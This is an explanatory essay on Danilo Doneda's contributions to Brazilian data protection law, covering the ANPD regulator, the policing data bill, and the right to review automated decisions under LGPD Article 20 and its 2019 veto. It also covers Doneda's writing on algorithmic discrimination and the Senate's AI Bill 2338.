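Doneda's 2010 slides already listed a supervisory authority as part of a data protection framework. Bill 5276 needed one because it deliberately left many questions open, such as which methods of anonymisation are good enough or when a company must tell its customers about a leak. Courts could settle these only one lawsuit at a time. The authority also had to supervise government databases, which is difficult for a body that takes orders from the government.

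Business associations opposed the creation of an authority in the first consultation. The telecoms association Sinditelebrasil asked the ministry to remove the authority from the draft entirely, arguing that prosecutors, the DPDC and the local consumer agencies already defended people's rights. The pay-television association added that a new body would be costly and complex. The existing bodies did win cases. In 2009, for example, federal prosecutors persuaded a court that the government could not make tracking chips compulsory in new cars. But none of these bodies specialised in data, and a company could receive different answers from each of them.

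That second problem helps explain why much of the private sector later changed its mind. By 2015 several business groups preferred one predictable regulator. In June 2018 seven of them signed a letter calling for an independent authority, together with 19 civil society groups, nine academic centres and the public prosecutors of the Federal District. One of the academic centres was CEDIS, which Doneda had helped found.

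The bill still gave tasks to a "competent body" without creating one, a gap Doneda had pointed out in April. Congress added the ANPD to the bill, but Temer vetoed those articles when he signed it, on the procedural ground that only the president may propose a new federal body. In December 2018 he issued a provisional measure that created the ANPD inside the president's office, and Congress confirmed the arrangement in Law 13.853 of 2019.

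This fixed the formal defect but made the regulator less independent. The law provided for the ANPD's technical autonomy, but placed it within the president's office even though it had to supervise government databases. Its first directors took office only in November 2020, two months after the LGPD came into force. The ANPD became a separate public entity in 2022 and a regulatory agency in 2026, with the same legal form as regulators such as Anatel.

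Tepedino credits Doneda with a decisive role in creating the regulator. Doneda's public support for an authority is easy to document, but there is no comparable record of his involvement in the decisions of 2018 and 2019.

### The council and the law for the police

Law 13.853 also set up the CNPD, an advisory council of 23 members from government, Congress, the justice system, business, labour, universities and civil society. The council can propose guidelines for national policy, suggest action to the ANPD, report each year on how the policy is working, and organise studies and public hearings. It cannot investigate companies, make binding rules or impose fines, and the ANPD is free to disregard its advice. The president appointed the first members in August 2021. Doneda, who had argued for the regulator's creation, held an unpaid seat representing the Chamber of Deputies.

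The Chamber had already given Doneda a more substantial drafting task in 2019, when it appointed him to a commission of jurists, with Mendes as rapporteur, to draft a data protection law for policing and criminal investigation. The LGPD does not apply to data that the state processes solely for public security, national defence or criminal investigation, and leaves these to a separate law. Tepedino mentions Doneda's membership of the commission but attributes no particular provision to him.

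The commission delivered its draft in November 2020. The draft relied mainly on legal authority and on limits of purpose and necessity, because consent makes little sense as a basis for police work when a suspect can hardly refuse. It also required a risk assessment before the police adopted intrusive surveillance technology. It assigned supervision to the National Council of Justice, which oversees the administration of the courts, rather than to the ANPD, which was then still part of the president's office.

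Congress had not passed such a law when Doneda died. Police files therefore remained largely outside the general system.

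## Automated decisions and artificial intelligence

Doneda ended his April 2018 talk to the Internet Steering Committee with a slide headed "Para além da proteção de dados" (beyond data protection). It listed the right to a review of decisions made entirely by a computer system and the right to learn the main elements and criteria behind them.

An earlier slide listed the usual rights over data, such as access, correction and objection. Those rights do little for someone when a computer refuses their loan application using accurate data. The applicant disputes the lender's conclusion, so a remedy has to address the decision itself. That is probably why Doneda gave the two rights their own heading, even though Bill 5276, the ministry's data protection bill, contained both.

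Brazilians already had similar rights in credit decisions. The credit history law of 2011 let people ask a lender to review a decision made exclusively by automated means. It also let them learn the main elements and criteria of a risk assessment, subject to business secrecy, and Doneda's slide uses nearly the same words. A general law would extend these rights to decisions by employers, insurers and public bodies.

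### Review, explanation and a human reviewer

A right to review requires an organisation to reconsider a decision, but it does not guarantee a different result or specify who or what must do the reviewing. A bank could run the same application through the same program again and count that as a review.

A right to an explanation gives people information but leaves the decision in place. That information is far more useful when it is specific. A lender might only list the factors its system uses for everybody, such as income, address and payment history. If it tells an applicant that her address lowered her score more than anything else, she can check that claim and argue against it.

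A right to human review means that a person must reconsider the automated decision. It matters most in unusual cases, where a person can weigh facts that the system cannot record. But a reviewer who lacks the time or authority to depart from the score adds very little. Doneda's slide does not mention a human reviewer, a requirement that Congress wrote into the LGPD later in 2018.

### What Doneda wrote about algorithms

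In 2016 Doneda and the computer scientist Virgílio Almeida published a four-page article, "What Is Algorithm Governance?", in the magazine *IEEE Internet Computing*. They were concerned that algorithms could discriminate, manipulate people and violate their privacy while remaining opaque to outsiders. They proposed choosing among measures, from legal regulation to purely technical ones, according to the kind of algorithm, its context and its risks. Some measures could apply to the data an algorithm uses, which gave data protection law a role in governing algorithms.

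Two years later, Doneda published a longer article, *Considerações iniciais sobre inteligência artificial, ética e autonomia pessoal* (2018), with Laura Schertel Mendes, Carlos Affonso Souza and Norberto Andrade. They observed that people had long used computers to do more of what they already did, such as calculating or sending messages. Newer systems also make decisions that people had thought of as their own. Many of these systems learn patterns from large sets of data instead of following rules fixed in advance, so there may be no written reason to give someone who asks why a decision was made.

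They mainly feared misrepresentation. An organisation that never meets a person knows them only through data, and that person can lose a loan or a job because of a mistake in the data or the algorithm. In the article, they treat this as damage to personality and autonomy as well as a financial loss, consistent with Doneda's earlier view that data deserve the same kind of protection as a person's name or image.

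The article explains how such systems come to discriminate. A system that learns from past decisions can repeat the prejudices in them. Even with correct data, it assesses individuals by the groups it puts them in, which the German jurist Gabriele Britz called "injustice by generalisation". The article gives the example of a person who lives in a poor district but earns more than the neighbours. A credit model that gives heavy weight to the address may assess this person wrongly even if it is accurate for the district as a whole.

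Two of their other examples involved credit. The German credit bureau SCHUFA lowered the scores of consumers who asked to see their own data, because people who did so were statistically more likely to default. Even if the correlation was sound, the practice penalised people for using a legal right, and Germany banned it in 2009. In the United States, a card company cut a black businessman's credit limit from $10,800 to $3,800 because he had shopped at stores popular with people who had poor credit histories.

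The company's letter shows that it judged him by the behaviour of other shoppers, but does not prove the authors' conclusion that race had certainly entered the American decision indirectly. Proving racial discrimination would require comparing how the rule affected black and white customers, and only the company had the data to do that. This supports the authors' more general point that secrecy makes discrimination hard to detect.

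Doneda and colleagues wanted automated decisions to be transparent, and wanted people to be able to take part in the process and correct the data it used. They thought data protection law could achieve only part of this, and recommended that companies adopt ethical frameworks for cases where the law gave no clear answer or where a company could do more than the law required. This recommendation is the weakest part of the article, since someone refused a loan cannot enforce the lender's code of ethics. Andrade was working on privacy policy at Facebook at the time, as his author's note discloses, and the article does not identify who wrote which part.

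The article also warns that people may lose control, skills and a sense of responsibility as they delegate more to machines. That list comes almost entirely from a 2018 paper in *Science Robotics*, as a footnote acknowledges, so it is poor evidence of Doneda's own thinking. The article is not hostile to automation, and it cites research suggesting that algorithms could improve hiring by reducing the effect of human prejudice.

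They saw a trend towards keeping people involved in decisions, but thought it impossible to specify how, or in which situations, the law should require this. Within a year, this question was the subject of a presidential veto.

### Legal personality for machines

The same article discusses whether a robot should be a legal person. In 2017 the European Parliament recommended considering an "electronic personality" for the most advanced robots. The idea was mainly a response to accidents. If a self-driving car injures someone, the manufacturer, the programmer and the company operating the car may each blame the others. A robot with legal personality could hold assets and pay the victim from them.

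The law already grants legal personality to companies and foundations, so it does not require a human body or mind. But the authors doubted that granting it to robots was the best way to compensate victims. Somebody would have to manage the robot's assets, and broad insurance might protect victims more efficiently without a new category of legal person. The European Parliament's resolution had also suggested compulsory insurance and a register of robots.

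Their objection was practical, and they still considered electronic personality a serious possibility. They thought that lawyers should also examine how people relate to machines. They noted that France and Portugal had begun to treat animals as sentient beings in law, and asked whether similar reasoning might one day apply to robots. They also asked whether a patient should have a right to refuse care from a robot, but answered neither question. At least in this joint work, Doneda was sceptical of personality as a solution to liability but did not take a final position on it.

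### A loan refused by a computer

Even before the LGPD, the applicant in the poor district would have had some protection if a lender's scoring system had refused her a loan without any employee looking at the case. In 2014 the Superior Court of Justice held that lenders could use credit scores without consumers' consent and keep the formula secret, but that consumers could ask which personal information counted towards the score and where it came from.

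Article 20 of the LGPD, as President Temer signed it in August 2018, went further. The applicant could ask for a human being to review the refusal, though the article did not entitle her to the loan. She could also demand clear and adequate information about the criteria and procedures behind the decision, subject to trade secrets. If the lender withheld information on those grounds, the data protection authority could audit the system for discrimination.

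This version never took effect, because the wording had changed more than once by the time the LGPD came into force in September 2020. Temer's provisional measure of December 2018 deleted the reference to a natural person. In May 2019 Congress restored human review in a more flexible form, as a new third paragraph of Article 20. The ANPD would write the detailed rules, taking into account the organisation's nature and size and how much data it processed. President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed that paragraph in July.

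| Version of Article 20 | Review of the refusal | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|
| LGPD as signed, August 2018 | Yes | A human being |
| Provisional measure, December 2018 | Yes | Not specified |
| Text approved by Congress, May 2019 | Yes | A human being, under rules set by the ANPD |
| Law after the veto, July 2019 | Yes | Not specified |

The final text, which Imprensa Nacional (2019) published in the official gazette, still gives people a right to request a review of decisions made solely by automated processing, expressly including decisions that define their credit profile. However, they can no longer insist that a person do the review. The amendment left the paragraphs on information and audits unchanged.

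That loss matters in her case because nothing in her file is wrong. She does live in the district, so running the same program again would produce the same refusal. A human reviewer could see from her payslips that she earns more than her neighbours. A second automated check that took proper account of her income might also work. But Article 20 does not require the review to consider anything that the first decision ignored.

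The word "solely" creates another difficulty. If an employee approves every refusal without reading it, the lender can claim that a person made the decision. A similar problem arises when a credit bureau calculates the score and a bank acts on it. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Brazilian courts do not have to follow that reading, though it would close a loophole.

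### The reasons for the veto

The government told Congress that requiring human review of every automated decision would make many companies' business models unworkable, especially those of start-ups. It also said the requirement would interfere with credit risk analysis and reduce the supply of consumer credit, affecting inflation and monetary policy.

The paragraph required a review only when someone asked for one, and the ANPD could set lighter rules for small companies. The cost to lenders was a reasonable concern, since a company that decides thousands of small loans a day cannot cheaply employ people to reconsider them all, but the government was objecting to a stricter rule than the one Congress had passed. It also gave no figures in its message to support the claim about inflation.

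European experience also weakened the objection. Since May 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has given people a right to human intervention in many automated decisions, and European lenders continued to use credit scores. A better argument for the veto is that human reviewers may bring back the prejudice that automation was supposed to remove. That is a good reason to check reviewers' decisions for bias, but the veto does not help an applicant the system has misjudged.

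Congress later overrode some of the vetoes to the same law. According to Câmara dos Deputados' *Lei nº 13.853, de 8 de julho de 2019* (2019), this restored the regulator's power to suspend an offender's database for up to six months and to prohibit data processing altogether. Congress did not restore the paragraph on human review of automated decisions, such as loan refusals.

### The Senate's commission of jurists

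In February 2022 the Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, created a commission of 18 jurists to draft a single text on artificial intelligence to replace three bills already in Congress. The Chamber had approved one of them, Bill 21 of 2020, which critics considered too general because it stated principles but imposed few duties. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a justice of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired the commission, and Mendes was its rapporteur. Doneda and Bruno Bioni were among the members.

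Tepedino writes in *Danilo Doneda, jurista exemplar, o amigo inesquecível* that Doneda took an active part in the group that drafted the final text. Senator Eduardo Gomes, later the Senate's rapporteur for the resulting bill, also praised his contribution, according to the Senado Federal's transcript of the August 2026 session. Neither links him to a particular clause. The whole commission wrote the text and delivered it to Pacheco in December 2022, the month Doneda died.

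The commission treated explanation, review and human involvement as separate rights. People affected by an AI system could ask for an explanation of a decision, recommendation or prediction. The explanation had to cover the system's logic, the data it used, the criteria and their weight in the person's case, and how much the system had contributed to the outcome. People could also contest results that significantly affected their interests and ask for human intervention. If human intervention was demonstrably impossible, the organisation had to provide an effective alternative.

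This would have been considerably better for the refused borrower than Article 20. The lender would have had to explain how her address counted against her, and could not have avoided this by having an employee sign the refusal. The commission also listed credit scoring as a high-risk use of AI, which carried further duties such as testing the system and assessing its effects on people's rights. The exception for impossible cases reflected the government's concern about cost, but the organisation would have borne the burden of proof.

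### Bill 2338 in Congress

Pacheco introduced the commission's text in May 2023 as Bill 2338. The Senate approved an amended version on 10 December 2024. It kept all three rights but limited them to people affected by high-risk systems. It also removed credit scoring from the bill's list of high-risk uses. The refused borrower could therefore rely on the new rights only if her loan counted as an essential service or the regulators added credit scoring to the list. Otherwise she would have only the rights in Article 20 and the credit history law.

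The Senate version would still help other people. For example, a job applicant rejected by an automated system could demand an explanation and a human review, because the bill classifies recruitment as high-risk.

The bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies, where progress has been slow. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote until the two houses could reach an agreement (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). The rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still writing his report (Correio do Povo, *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento*). The bill was still in the Chamber on 7 July (Senado Notícias, 2026, *Senado vai celebrar Dia da Proteção de Dados e terá frente parlamentar*). In late August, during the election campaign, PB Agora still named Ribeiro as rapporteur (2026,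 *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital*). If the Chamber changes the text, the Senate will have to consider the changes before the bill can go to the president.

Human review may also return through consumer law. In June 2026, the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a bill on the rights of AI consumers (TeleSíntese, *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA*, 2026). The bill would give consumers a right to human review of automated decisions and require transparency and audits to detect discrimination.
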